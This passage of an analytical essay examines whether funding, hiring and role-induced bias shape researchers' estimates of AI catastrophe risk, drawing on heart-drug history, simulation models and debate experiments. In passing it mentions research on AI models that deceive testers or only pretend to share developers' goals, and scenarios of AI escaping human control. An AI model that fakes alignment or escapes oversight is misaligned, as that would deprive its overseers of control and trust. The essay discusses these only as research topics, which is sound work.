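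The ten months between Altman's post and OpenAI's launch are weaker evidence than Legg's two years, because someone may plan a company long before announcing it. Dario Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016 while working at Google, and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. His concern about safety therefore came before Anthropic, but not before an AI company was paying him.

These dates are good evidence that funding did not produce the pioneers' original opinions. They are much weaker evidence about why the pioneers still hold them, since such convictions can become hard to give up. The dates also don't show how funders chose their grantees. If a donor gives only to people already worried about AI, every grantee's views will predate the money, even though the donor is deciding which views get a platform.

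There is usually too little evidence to apply the test to people who entered the field later. A student who began to worry about AI in 2024, when funding for AI safety was plentiful, could find courses, fellowships and salaries. The student may have reached the view through arguments alone, and might have reached it in 2002 as well. But an outsider cannot tell whether this is so unless the student wrote the view down before applying for anything.

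### Why people join labs and safety projects

Field and colleagues' interviewees suggested that believers in rapid AI progress tend to join the labs. Anthropic's early years clearly do not fit the further claim that people who think AI is safe join while people who think it dangerous stay away. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that its seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders took safety too lightly, though some former employees also mentioned personal conflicts. Early staff, most of whom came from the AI safety community and many from effective altruism, joined partly because they were worried about AI.

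Some people who worry about AI risk still choose to work at AI labs. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes moving to the lab after nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work. Carlsmith had led a team there that investigated the beliefs behind the funder's priorities, including whether AI would arrive soon and whether it would be bad. The new job was to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Communications staff at both organisations saw the post before it was published, so it is not fully independent testimony, but it does show that someone with a long-standing professional interest in AI's dangers chose to work at a lab.

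Colleagues can influence a researcher's choice of job as much as opinions about risk do. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls choosing in 2022 between a job at Anthropic and a two-month contract with OpenAI's governance team. Vendrov leaned towards OpenAI, where the work would involve a friend and probably less stress. Then an Anthropic co-founder talked with Vendrov about how to make AI go well and mentioned being trusted by serious people in Washington. Vendrov now considers that conversation the moment of decision. Vendrov wrote from memory four years later, and people sometimes misjudge why they chose something. But the account is about a persuasive colleague and the prospect of influence, and nothing in it suggests that a higher or lower estimate of risk would have changed the outcome.

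Many lab employees may not have strong opinions about AI risk that affect where they work. One OpenAI employee has said that most people there see their job much as people elsewhere do, and care about money, enjoyable work, pleasant colleagues and their families. The same employee said that many people who are very worried about extinction refuse to join OpenAI. Even if these people are a minority and most recruits think little about the question, their refusal lowers the average level of concern among staff. This account is one employee's impression, so it doesn't establish how common these attitudes are.

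Researchers outside the labs often lacked an opinion too, at least until recently. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* summarises Vael Gates's interviews with nearly 100 researchers around 2022, only 39% of whom had heard of AI alignment. Some interviewees thought the problem was important and planned to work on it, while others felt unqualified. Worried researchers who feel unqualified may stay in ordinary machine learning, which would make the views of safety researchers and other researchers overlap more than if everyone acted on their convictions.

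The same analysis reports a survey of 61 people for AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course. Only two planned to seek funding as their next step, but most planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship. These usually come with pay, so money may still have attracted them. Researchers who had thought most about advanced AI tended to be more concerned about it, but the concern could have come before or after the thinking, as with familiarity in Field's survey.

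### Growth and selective exit

A workforce's average opinion can change a great deal as it grows. Nolan reports that Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and that three former employees and two other people familiar with the company described difficulty keeping its safety culture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) cites investor Paul Kedrosky's estimate that the median employee has been there about nine months. If that is right, half the staff arrived during 2026, when Anthropic was already rich and famous.

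If a lab begins with 100 people who put the risk of catastrophe at 30% and then hires 4,900 who put it at 10%, the average falls to 10.4%, even if every original employee stays and keeps the same opinion. Whether Anthropic has changed in this way is uncertain, because the accounts Nolan collected concern culture rather than newcomers' views of the risk. But some of the most worried researchers now have a reason not to apply. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers Adler knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed.

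Departures can change the average as well. Take a lab with 50 staff who put the risk at 30% and 50 who put it at 10%, for an average of 20%. If 30 of the worried staff leave, 20 people at 30% and 50 people at 10% remain. The new average is

(20 × 30% + 50 × 10%) ÷ 70 ≈ 15.7%.

Surveys before and after the departures would show the lab's average risk estimate falling by more than four percentage points, even though the 70 people who stayed averaged 15.7% throughout.

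The departures also affect comparisons with other employers. Suppose the 30 leavers join a university department where 30 researchers put the risk at 10%. The department's average doubles to 20%. The lab's average had been 10 points above the department's and is now about 4 points below it. A critic who saw only the second survey might conclude that lab money makes people complacent.

Safety organisations can lose people for the opposite reason, since someone at a safety nonprofit who decides that the danger is small has good reason to find other work. If the nonprofit began with the same 100 opinions as the lab and lost 30 of its less worried staff, its average would rise from 20% to about 24.3%. The remaining researchers might seem to have grown more alarmed as their funding continued, even though the average rose only because sceptics had left.

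Most departures are harder to classify than these. Researchers leave for better pay, because of stress, or because they feel sidelined. Someone who leaves after being sidelined for being worried is leaving partly because of their view and partly because of how their employer treated it. The job may also affect who wants to leave. If two equally worried people join a lab and one becomes less worried there, that person is more likely to stay. A survey of the remaining staff would then record a change of mind that the job caused, but it would miss the colleague who was still worried.

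## How funders can tilt a field by choosing whom to pay

Employers and funders also sort researchers, by deciding who gets jobs and grants. If a funder favours people who already hold a certain view, that view gets more papers and more students, even if no grantee changes their mind. Holman and Bruner describe how this happened with heart drugs, and use a computer model to test whether selection alone could mislead a whole field.

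### The heart drugs

An arrhythmia, or irregular heartbeat, comes before most heart attacks. In 1979 the Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown suggested that suppressing arrhythmias might prevent heart attacks, but warned that the available drugs could make some arrhythmias worse and that most patients needed no treatment. Lown's group treated only high-risk patients with the drugs and judged the results by counting deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, who were more enthusiastic about the drugs, measured whether a drug made the heartbeat more regular, which took days or weeks and cost far less.

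Drug companies funded both of them and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should evaluate such drugs. One speaker argued that counting deaths was unreasonably expensive, and another that Lown's system for grading patients was unsuitable for research. Researchers who disagreed attended, but none gave the talks on measuring efficacy.

Winkle later found that the drugs might have deadly side effects and began to test them more rigorously. The companies cancelled Winkle's contracts. Researchers who kept to the quick test kept their funding, published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on FDA advisory panels. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. The drugs were so widely prescribed that they had probably killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

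Morganroth recommended the same method in 1986 as he had in 1978, before he worked with industry. Industry scientists often answer suspicion by pointing out that they trained at the same universities, under the same supervisors, as everyone else. In this case, the research as a whole could still be biased even if that were true of every scientist. Many industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger, which they would hardly have done if the companies had bought their opinions.

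However, Winkle changed course after seeing evidence of harm, and Morganroth might have done the same without company funding. The cancelled contracts also gave other researchers a reason to keep their doubts to themselves. Two publications by one person, eight years apart, cannot rule out either effect.

Broader evidence from medicine is also consistent with selection. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, cite reviews which found that company-sponsored drug studies favour the sponsor's product more often than independent studies do, although the sponsored studies' methods are at least as good by the usual checks. Companies could produce this pattern by funding researchers whose honestly chosen methods tend to favour their products. But they could also produce it by comparing their drug with a poorly chosen dose of a rival, or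 by leaving disappointing results unpublished.

### How the model works

In Holman and Bruner's model, 20 researchers choose between giving patients no drug, which succeeds 50% of the time, and giving them a drug, which succeeds 45% of the time. In each round, every researcher runs trials of the option they currently think is better, then updates their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. Without funding, a researcher runs between 50 and 100 trials a round.

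Researchers also measure success in different ways. In the model, each researcher has a personal success rate for each option, drawn from a bell curve around the true rate. If the curves have no spread, every researcher's method favours A (no treatment). As the spread grows, more researchers' methods make the drug look better than no treatment, though none of the researchers is cheating.

The company funds researcher i if that person's method flatters the drug by more than a threshold T:

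pᵢ(B) > p(B) + T.

With T = 0.03, a researcher qualifies for funding if their method gives the drug a success rate above 48%. If the bell curve has a standard deviation of three percentage points, about three of the 20 researchers qualify. Each funded researcher runs F extra trials a round, and Holman and Bruner compare F = 0, 20 and 100.

In each round there is also a 2% chance that one researcher leaves. The replacement arrives with random beliefs but learns a method from one of the remaining researchers, chosen with probability proportional to the number of trials each one runs. Suppose three of the 19 who remain have company funding, and everyone would run 75 trials without it. With no funding, the newcomer has a 16% chance of learning from one of those three. If funding gives each of them F = 20 extra trials, the chance is 19%, and with F = 100 it is 30%.

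Even without industry money, the researchers become less likely to settle on the better option as their methods become more varied. Industry funding lowers the chance further, and more funding lowers it more. If everyone uses the same methods, the funding has no effect, because the company can't use differences in method to choose whom to fund. The general pattern holds whether the researchers have many connections or few.

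In this model, a funder can change the beliefs of a whole field just by selecting grantees for the methods they already use. Unfunded researchers see the extra results, and newcomers learn the favoured methods. Funded researchers see more results from their own methods, which make the drug look good, and may become more confident in it than they would otherwise have been. This happens even though nobody in the model gives an argument more credit because of who is paying.

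### Why rewarding merit can make it worse

A public agency that tries to fund the best researchers, regardless of what industry wants, can make the problem worse. This happened in Holman and Bruner's model when the agency funded anyone who ran more than 75 trials a round (with T = 0.04 and F = 20), because it counted the trials that the company had paid for.

In the model, the number of trials researchers produce on their own is spread evenly between 50 and 100, so half of those without company money pass the agency's threshold of 75. A researcher for whom the company pays for 20 extra trials needs only 55 of their own, and 90% of researchers have that many. Researchers the company funds are therefore much more likely to win public money too. In the real case, many of the industry-funded heart researchers also had grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American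 medical research.

When the agency ignored industry-funded trials, the researchers did much better. But Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto object that a real agency would struggle to identify these trials, since researchers often don't disclose industry money. Evidence from social media research supports this objection. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) studied 295 papers from leading journals and found that 49% had authors with recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, but that readers could identify a tie from the paper itself in only 20%. For academics who edited such papers, public funding records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded them.

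### A funder that has to learn whom to pick

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto also argue that Holman and Bruner's model makes selection too easy, because the company in it knows in advance how each researcher's method will perform. No real funder knows this. In Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto's model, the company starts out ignorant and learns by trial and error.

In the simulation, 100 scientists test a true hypothesis that the company would prefer them to reject. Their methods confirm it 55% of the time on average, but the rate varies between scientists. The company keeps a running score for each scientist it has funded, raising it after a convenient result and lowering it after an inconvenient one. Half the time it ignores the scores and chooses at random, so that it does not commit too early to someone who produced a convenient result by luck. Each simulation lasts 400 rounds.

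The company chooses which scientists to fund, but the results they produce are honest. All the scientists see these results and add them to their own starting evidence. For example, a scientist might start with 600 points for the hypothesis and 400 against. If the company funds 1,000 studies, of which 350 support the hypothesis and 650 do not, the totals become 950 for and 1,050 against, and the scientist stops believing the hypothesis.

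The learning company still misled the field, and did so more easily when methods varied more. If the success rates have a standard deviation of two percentage points, almost no scientist rejects the hypothesis more often than not, so the company has hardly anyone suitable to find. With a standard deviation of ten points, about 31 of the 100 scientists reject it more often than not.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto then added a second funder that picked scientists at random. When it was the only funder, all the scientists in the plotted runs came to believe the truth. When it competed with the company, agreement on the truth took longer and sometimes never came, but the company needed more varied methods to lead the field to the wrong conclusion. Both funders could pay as many scientists as they liked, so the result does not show whether a small lottery could offset a much richer company.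 Actual proposals for research lotteries usually have funders reject weak applications first and draw lots among the rest.

### How prior views become a share of the papers

Suppose a field has 100 researchers who each write two papers a year, and 20 of them think AI is very dangerous. A safety funder then pays those 20 enough to write three more papers a year each. Every year, ten researchers leave at random and ten newcomers arrive. The newcomers adopt the worried view in proportion to its share of that year's papers, and the funder pays any who do.

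| | Worried researchers | Their papers | All papers | Worried share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the grants | 20 | 40 | 200 | 20% |
| First year of grants | 20 | 100 | 260 | 38% |
| Ten years later | 41 | 205 | 323 | 63% |

In the first year, the share of papers by worried researchers almost doubles, though a survey of the researchers would show no change. After ten years, a survey would also show twice as many worried researchers. None of the original 100 has changed their mind, but many newcomers hold a view they would not have held without the grants.

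This result depends heavily on the assumption that newcomers are influenced by what others publish. If they weren't, the worried share of papers would stay at about 38%. The arithmetic is the same if a company pays 20 unworried researchers in a field where the other 80 are worried.

### Varied methods in AI risk research

Industrial selection requires researchers with varied methods, a system that rewards output, and selective funders. AI safety researchers certainly use varied methods. Some examine a model's internal workings (interpretability), some try to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming), and others study idealised agents mathematically (agent foundations).

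As with the heart drugs, the choice of method can make one conclusion more likely. A researcher who searches hard for situations where an AI model deceives its developers will find more alarming behaviour than one who samples ordinary conversations. Even if both report their results accurately, a funder could make the literature more alarming or more reassuring by paying for only one kind of study.

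*Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, and work on understanding models fell from 55.9% to 32.5%. Work on attacking, defending and constraining models rose from 18% to 60%. *Whose Safety?* links the shift to the spread of large language models, which gave researchers new systems to attack and defend, though funders' preferences could also have contributed. The 2020 percentages are consistent with a total of as few as 34 papers, so they may be unreliable.

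Funders can also choose which questions to fund. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) points out that industrial selection does not require anyone to use a bad method, and that a company can strengthen the effect by publicising the convenient results. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note, for example, that Coca-Cola has paid for a good deal of research on inactivity as a cause of obesity. Inactivity may well contribute to obesity, but a literature full of such studies draws attention away from sugar.

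### Rewards for output

Funded AI research tends to be cited more, especially when the funding comes from industry. Gnewuch and Ruas found that 12% of industry-funded papers at leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022 were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared safety research from five AI companies and six American universities. The universities produced about twice as many papers on safety and reliability, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for such work than any of the universities.

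These figures do not show that funding caused the attention. Companies may fund or hire researchers who would have been widely cited anyway, and company staff can study models that outsiders cannot. But industrial selection works as long as the people a funder picks become more prominent and pass on their methods.

Newcomers to AI safety often learn from established researchers. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a guide for mathematicians, recommends two programmes, MATS and SPAR, that pair beginners with mentors for a first project. One group of MATS mentees works with Coefficient Giving, and their tasks can include evaluating proposals and persuading potential grantees to take up neglected work, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. Mentors could easily pass on their methods and opinions this way, but none of these sources measures whether mentees come to share their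 mentors' views of the risk.

Social media research has better data on who receives company support. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues added up the years in which each of 1,210 authors had company funding or collaborations, and found that the top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the total. Only 21% of the authors had any tie to a company, so the top 10% were about half of those with ties, and the concentration is less extreme than it sounds. Still, authors with six or more papers in the journals studied almost always had ties, and editors were more likely to have them than authors in general.

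Papers with company ties were also unusually common in research on why users share misinformation, and unusually rare in research on how platforms behave. A company preference for work that blames users would explain this pattern. However, the study did not record what the researchers thought before the companies supported them, so the companies may have selected them, changed their interests, or offered data that suited certain questions.

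### How safety funders choose grantees

The largest AI safety funder openly chooses what to fund by topic and method. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, issued in 2025 before the organisation became Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical research in 21 areas. It starred eight areas as favourites, including experiments on whether AI models only pretend to share their developers' goals. It set a high bar for three others, including conceptual work on the risks from powerful AI. Open Philanthropy said that the list leaned toward areas its evaluators knew well and was not meant as an objective ranking.

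The call described two scenarios in which AI systems escape human control, and warned applicants that they might have to connect their proposals to these concerns. But it also encouraged applications from people who had barely thought about the topics. A sceptic could have applied to test whether models fake their goals, and found that they rarely do. The call therefore selected more for interest in certain dangers than for belief that they are large.

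Grants to individuals depended more on outlook. Open Philanthropy's *Career development and transition funding* paid for things like degrees, internships and independent study. The funder was particularly interested in people who had "deeply engaged" with questions about global catastrophic risk or the long-term future. Applicants had to explain how their intended career could reduce such risks or otherwise improve the long-term future. A person who thinks the risks negligible would find that explanation hard to write, even after engaging deeply with the arguments. These grants also reached people early in their careers, when funding can determine whether they enter the field.

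Other programmes left more room for dissent. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* was open to contributions to public debate about AI's positive and negative effects. *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* lists track record and strategic judgment among its criteria. Rewarding a track record favours people whom earlier grants made productive, much as the public agency does in Holman and Bruner's model. Strategic judgment is harder to assess neutrally, because evaluators may think people who agree with them have better judgment.

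Very few people make these funding decisions. In late 2025, the job advertisement *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety* said that Open Philanthropy's technical safety team had three grantmakers and expected to give away more than $130 million that year, up from $40 million in 2024. The team expected to rely heavily on grantmakers' opinions of individual grants and often of whole research agendas. It wanted candidates with well-developed views on how severe the risk of an AI catastrophe is.

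More money may soon pass through a similarly small group. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post recruiting for Coefficient Giving, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, but depend on a tiny number of advisers. If those advisers hold similar views, dozens of donors would add little variety to the work that gets funded. Besides choosing among applicants, grantmakers look for promising work themselves and help to start new projects, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

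All of this makes selection by prior view likely, especially in the career grants, but it does not show how strong the selection is. Measuring that would require comparing the success rates of equally qualified applicants with different views of the risk, and none of these documents includes those rates.

### How a frontier lab screens its staff

Anthropic also screens for attitudes, though not obviously for reassuring ones. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that candidates have a culture interview that includes a question about putting the company's mission ahead of its future share price. One applicant recalled an interviewer asking how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Another person wrote on an anonymous forum that they had admitted they would be unhappy, and that the interviewer had not seemed to like the answer.

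If answers like that count against candidates, the interview may favour people who take the dangers of AI seriously. That could make Anthropic's staff more worried about AI, the opposite of what critics of industry money usually expect. But the question would also favour people who care little about money, and only people willing to help build advanced AI apply in the first place. Some candidates for technology jobs pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching, so a good answer may reflect preparation more than conviction.

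Two former employees told Axios that the question was not originally part of the hiring process, and forum posts suggest candidates were being asked it by 2025. Anthropic may have added it because the company's wealth was attracting people with other motives. Axios does not report how much the answer affects hiring, and other labs may select for quite different attitudes.

### Where the comparison with heart drugs fails

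The people who built these models chose the true answer in advance. The drug's real success rate is 45%, so a method that gives 48% is biased by three points. Nobody knows the real probability of an AI catastrophe, so nobody can calculate how far a grantee's method overstates or understates it. A safety funder that prefers worried researchers may be leading the field away from the truth, or it may be supporting neglected researchers who are right.

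The dispute over heart drugs also ended with a decisive test, in which researchers gave the drugs to some patients and not to others and counted the deaths. AI researchers can test whether a model conceals its abilities or whether a safeguard stops an attack, but people who accept the same result may still disagree about what it implies for human extinction. An error that funding introduced could therefore last longer in AI research than it did in cardiology.

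Both models also have a single biased funder, sometimes alongside a neutral one. AI risk research has several, with different interests, and their effects will not necessarily cancel out. In the example of 100 researchers, the safety funder paid for 60 extra papers in the first year. If a company paid unworried researchers for another 60, the worried share of papers would fall from 38% to 31%, still well above the original 20%. The company would have to pay for 240 papers, rather than 60, to bring the share back to 20%.

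Rival funders also sometimes want similar research. Strauss and colleagues found that AI companies increasingly concentrate on aligning and testing models before release, and much of Open Philanthropy's list covers similar work. Only 4% of the companies' safety and reliability papers, and 6% of the universities', addressed high-stakes issues in everyday use, such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial advice. A lab and a safety funder could disagree about the chance of extinction and still leave the same questions to researchers neither pays.

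## How a job or grant can change what researchers believe

A job or grant can change what a researcher sincerely believes, and the researcher may not notice. This is different from selection, where a funder picks researchers for views they already hold. Suppose a researcher, Dana, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and would be equally happy at a frontier lab or a safety nonprofit. Joining either one could change Dana's estimate, for several reasons.

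### Four ways a position could change a belief

Dana might weigh evidence to suit their own interests. Suppose Dana joins the lab and receives shares that would lose value if governments restricted AI. Dana then reads two papers, one in which a model deceived its testers and one in which a safeguard stopped a model from doing so, and looks much harder for flaws in the first. Dana's estimate falls to 15%. At the nonprofit, whose donors worry about catastrophe, Dana might look harder for flaws in the second paper and end up at 25%. If self-interest works this way, people's views should move towards positions that benefit their employer and hardly move on questions where the employer has nothing to gain.

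Colleagues could also change Dana's mind. A new employee hears their opinions every day, including assumptions that nobody there bothers to defend, such as that AI will soon match human researchers. After a year, Dana may treat such an assumption as common knowledge, whether or not it benefits the employer. If colleagues have this effect, newcomers' views would move towards the average view of their own team, and the views of people with the same employer and the same pay would diverge if they worked in different teams.

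People also want to believe they chose well, so someone who turned down a better job to work on AI safety has a reason to believe that the danger is real. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) cites a 1959 experiment in which Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people do a boring task and then tell others it was enjoyable. Compared with a group that received no money, people who received $1 rated the task 1.8 points more interesting on a scale from −5 to 5, while people who received $20 rated it only 0.4 points more interesting. The usual explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to mislead someone, while people who got $1 had to find another reason and came to believe what they had said. Each comparison involved only 40 people, so the numbers are rough. If the same thing happens in careers, the people who gave up the most for a job would change their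 views the most, whereas self-interest predicts the largest changes in people who gain the most.

Finally, Dana may study only the questions that someone pays for. Suppose there are 40 findings about AI risk, 20 alarming and 20 reassuring. Dana has a grant to study failures, and so reads 15 of the alarming findings and five of the reassuring ones. If Dana forgets that the grant shaped this sample, the evidence will seem 75% alarming instead of 50%. If this is what changes Dana's views, they should change again when the topic changes, even if the employer stays the same, and people who study the same topic for different employers should come to agree.

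### Experts and advocates with randomly assigned sides

These processes are hard to see in ordinary workplaces because researchers and employers choose each other. Courts have the same problem because lawyers look for expert witnesses who are likely to support their side, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains. A prosecution expert who reaches a harsh conclusion may therefore have held harsh views all along. Experiments can rule this out by assigning experts to sides at random.

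For the 2013 study *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The experts scored each offender on two widely used instruments for assessing risk. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores, and the largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. A difference that large would put the average prosecution expert above about 80% of the defence experts.

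Expert witnesses are more like AI researchers than advocates are, because their profession expects them to be objective. Otzipka and Volbert (2026) report in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* that the side these experts worked for had more effect on their results with the less standardised of two instruments. Estimating the chance of human extinction requires far more judgement than using either instrument.

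However, Otzipka and Volbert's own experiment had weaker results. They gave 159 psychologists and psychology students the same ambiguous case file about suspected child abuse, with a letter from the defence, from a lawyer for the alleged victim, or from the court. Participants working for the alleged victim's lawyer rated the allegation about seven points more credible, on a 100-point scale, than those working for the defence, but the differences between the groups fell just short of statistical significance. When participants listed the evidence that had persuaded them most, those working for the defence did lean significantly more towards evidence against the allegation. But each letter also contained arguments for its sender's position, so participants may have responded partly to those arguments and not just to who employed them. Two earlier teams had used the same materials as each other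 and got conflicting results, so the effect of working for one side is not reliable.

Schwardmann and colleagues studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. The organisers announced a topic and randomly assigned each team to argue for or against it. After 15 minutes of preparation, the debaters gave the probability that certain factual statements were true. For a debate about free movement in the European Union, one statement concerned how many people in Britain saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area. The debaters also estimated the chance that teams arguing their side would win most of the parallel debates, excluding their own. They could win money for accurate answers.

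The two groups had the same average factual beliefs before they knew their sides. After preparing, they were about seven points apart on the factual statements and six points apart on the strength of the two sides, in each case towards the position they had to argue. Both gaps were about a quarter of a standard deviation. At that stage, debaters' assigned side had no clear effect on how they divided money between charities related to the topic.

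After an hour of hearing the other side's arguments, gaps of about five and eight points remained. At the two online competitions, the effect on factual beliefs was still 80% as large the next day. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. Debaters who were more experienced than average showed less than half as much bias about facts as the others, but no less bias about the strength of their side.

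*Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) found a larger effect. In the experiment, 391 law students acted as lawyers or judges in a mock Supreme Court case about insider trading. Afterwards, 50% of those who had argued for the government predicted it would win, compared with 20% of those who had argued against it and 40% of those who had played judges. Most students had received their roles within the previous 40 minutes, but the gap was about the same among those who had known their roles for five days. Reminding students to answer as neutral observers made no detectable difference either, though both comparisons are too imprecise to rule out moderate effects.

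Spamann points out that a 30-point gap could arise if the role changed the predictions of 30% of the students and left the other 70% unaffected, so the gap does not mean that everyone was biased. It shows only that at least one side was biased, not which one. If lab staff and safety grantees drifted apart in the same way, nobody could tell from the gap alone whether the labs had made people too calm or the funders had made them too worried.

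Working for a side was enough to change these participants' views, even though none of them earned more by believing in it and the debaters could lose money by doing so. Money can also have its own effect. Schwardmann and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhuoqiong Chen and Tobias Gesche in which participants who earned a commission for recommending a particular investment were 17 percentage points more likely than others to choose it for themselves. A rule against financial conflicts of interest might therefore remove some of a job's influence, but a researcher with no shares and a modest salary could still come to share their employer's views.

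### Bargaining and the order of evidence

Research on bargaining gives a better idea of how a role changes a judgement. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments in which people on opposite sides of a dispute each judged fairness in their own favour. In the best-known experiment, participants took the role of either a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 after an accident or the driver being sued. Both sides read the same 27 pages about the case, then said what settlement would be fair and predicted how much a judge had awarded after reading the same pages. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that, on average, people in the motorcyclist's role predicted an award almost twice as large as people in the driver's role did.

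In a 1995 version with 94 participants, some people learned their role before reading the case and others only afterwards. When people knew their role first, the gap between the two sides' predictions was about $25,500 larger, and the gap in what they considered fair was about $26,000 larger. If people just said whatever suited their role, the order should not have mattered so much. Babcock and Loewenstein conclude that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information. A 2019 replication found effects about half as large, which is still sizeable.

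A job probably has less effect on the views of researchers who worked through the arguments about AI risk before taking it than on those who first met the arguments as employees. An engineer who never thought about AI catastrophe before joining a lab might be especially likely to adopt the lab's view, and a student who first hears the arguments on a fellowship might likewise be especially likely to adopt the view of the safety funder paying for it.

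More information does not necessarily reduce self-serving bias. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, found that giving negotiators more background on a dispute made their ideas of fairness more self-serving, although bargaining with the other side made them less so. Warning people about the bias did not help either. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff report that people who learned about it expected their opponent to have it but seemed to think that they were immune themselves. A researcher's statement that a grant has not affected their judgement may therefore be sincere and still be poor evidence.

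Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case worked much better. In an experiment with 98 business students, this reduced the average gap between the two sides' predictions from $21,783 to $4,676, and the share of pairs who failed to settle from 35% to 4%. The instructions also mentioned that judges' awards often disappoint both sides, which may explain part of the improvement. Even so, the result suggests that biased judgements can change. A lab or a safety funder could ask its researchers to write down the best case against its own position and see whether their estimates changed.

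### What carries over to judgements about AI

Experiments that assign roles at random show that a role can change sincere beliefs in either direction, so the results apply as much to safety grantees as to lab staff. They do not show how much of the gap between the two groups arose this way. Schwardmann and colleagues found that the average effect on their debaters was only about a fifth as large as in seven laboratory studies. They suggest this may be because journals prefer striking results and laboratory researchers choose topics on which people are easily swayed. Suppose that a lab job and a safety grant pushed people apart by seven points, as the debaters' sides did for factual beliefs. Two researchers who would both have put the risk from AI at 20% might then put it at 16.5% and 23.5%. That difference is small compared with the range of published estimates, which run from near zero to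 80% or more.

Years in a job could affect a researcher's beliefs much more than minutes in a debate, because the researcher is repeatedly exposed to the same incentives and colleagues. But the effect might also wear off as the researcher learns more. The experiments provide little evidence either way. An earlier study that Spamann cites found a similar bias in law students who had typically spent over 30 hours on a case, so the bias neither vanished nor clearly grew over several weeks. The experiments are particularly weak evidence about the influence of colleagues, because no participant spent a year in a new workplace.

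Lawyers and debaters also find out who won, so they have some chance to notice overconfidence. Researchers who estimate the chance of extinction get no such feedback. In the debates, more experienced debaters showed less bias about facts but not about the strength of their own side, and arguments about AI catastrophe are more like judging the strength of a side than judging facts.

Another difference is that a prosecutor wants a high risk score, whereas a frontier lab may have reasons to welcome either low or high estimates of AI risk. If employees disagree about which would help their employer, self-interest may push them in different directions and leave their average view unchanged.

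### Money and the choice of questions

Better evidence exists on how money changes what scientists study. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) examined how biomedical scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) offered money for particular topics. Each competition set aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (2019), Myers's account of the work in progress, describes comparing scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the NIH's chosen topic. Both effects faded after four to five years.

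Myers also used scientists' decisions about which competitions to enter to estimate how much money it would take for them to change direction. To change their research by 30%, a common amount in the data, scientists would need to expect roughly $4 million, which is more than any of the NIH's usual grants. Most money therefore went to people who were already working on something similar. American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that scientists' earlier work affected whether they applied far more than the amount on offer did. Being among the 1% of scientists whose work was closest to the topic had roughly 100 times as much effect on the chance of applying as being at the 80th percentile.

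If AI researchers are like the scientists Myers studied, an ordinary grant from a safety funder or a company will mostly attract people who are already close to the topic, which is again selection. Smaller grants may be enough to redirect AI researchers, because they seldom need a new laboratory to change topic, and students who have not yet specialised may need even less. But Myers measured the content of papers, not opinions, and a scientist can move into brain tumour research for the money without changing their mind about anything.

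The money can change a researcher's belief only if the researcher also forgets that they have seen a lopsided selection of the evidence. The debaters seem to have done something like this. During their 15 minutes of preparation, they came up with an average of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounted for 14% of the effect on factual beliefs and 44% of the effect on confidence in their side. These percentages depend on statistical assumptions because the experiment didn't randomize how many arguments debaters had for each side. But every debater knew why they had been looking for arguments on one side, and on average they still failed to allow for it. An AI researcher with a five-year grant to look for dangerous behaviour, or to demonstrate safeguards, could easily make the same mistake.

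### Pay and learning

Some researchers who change their minds after moving to a new job may be responding reasonably to new evidence, such as the unreleased models that lab staff see or the arguments that safety researchers read.

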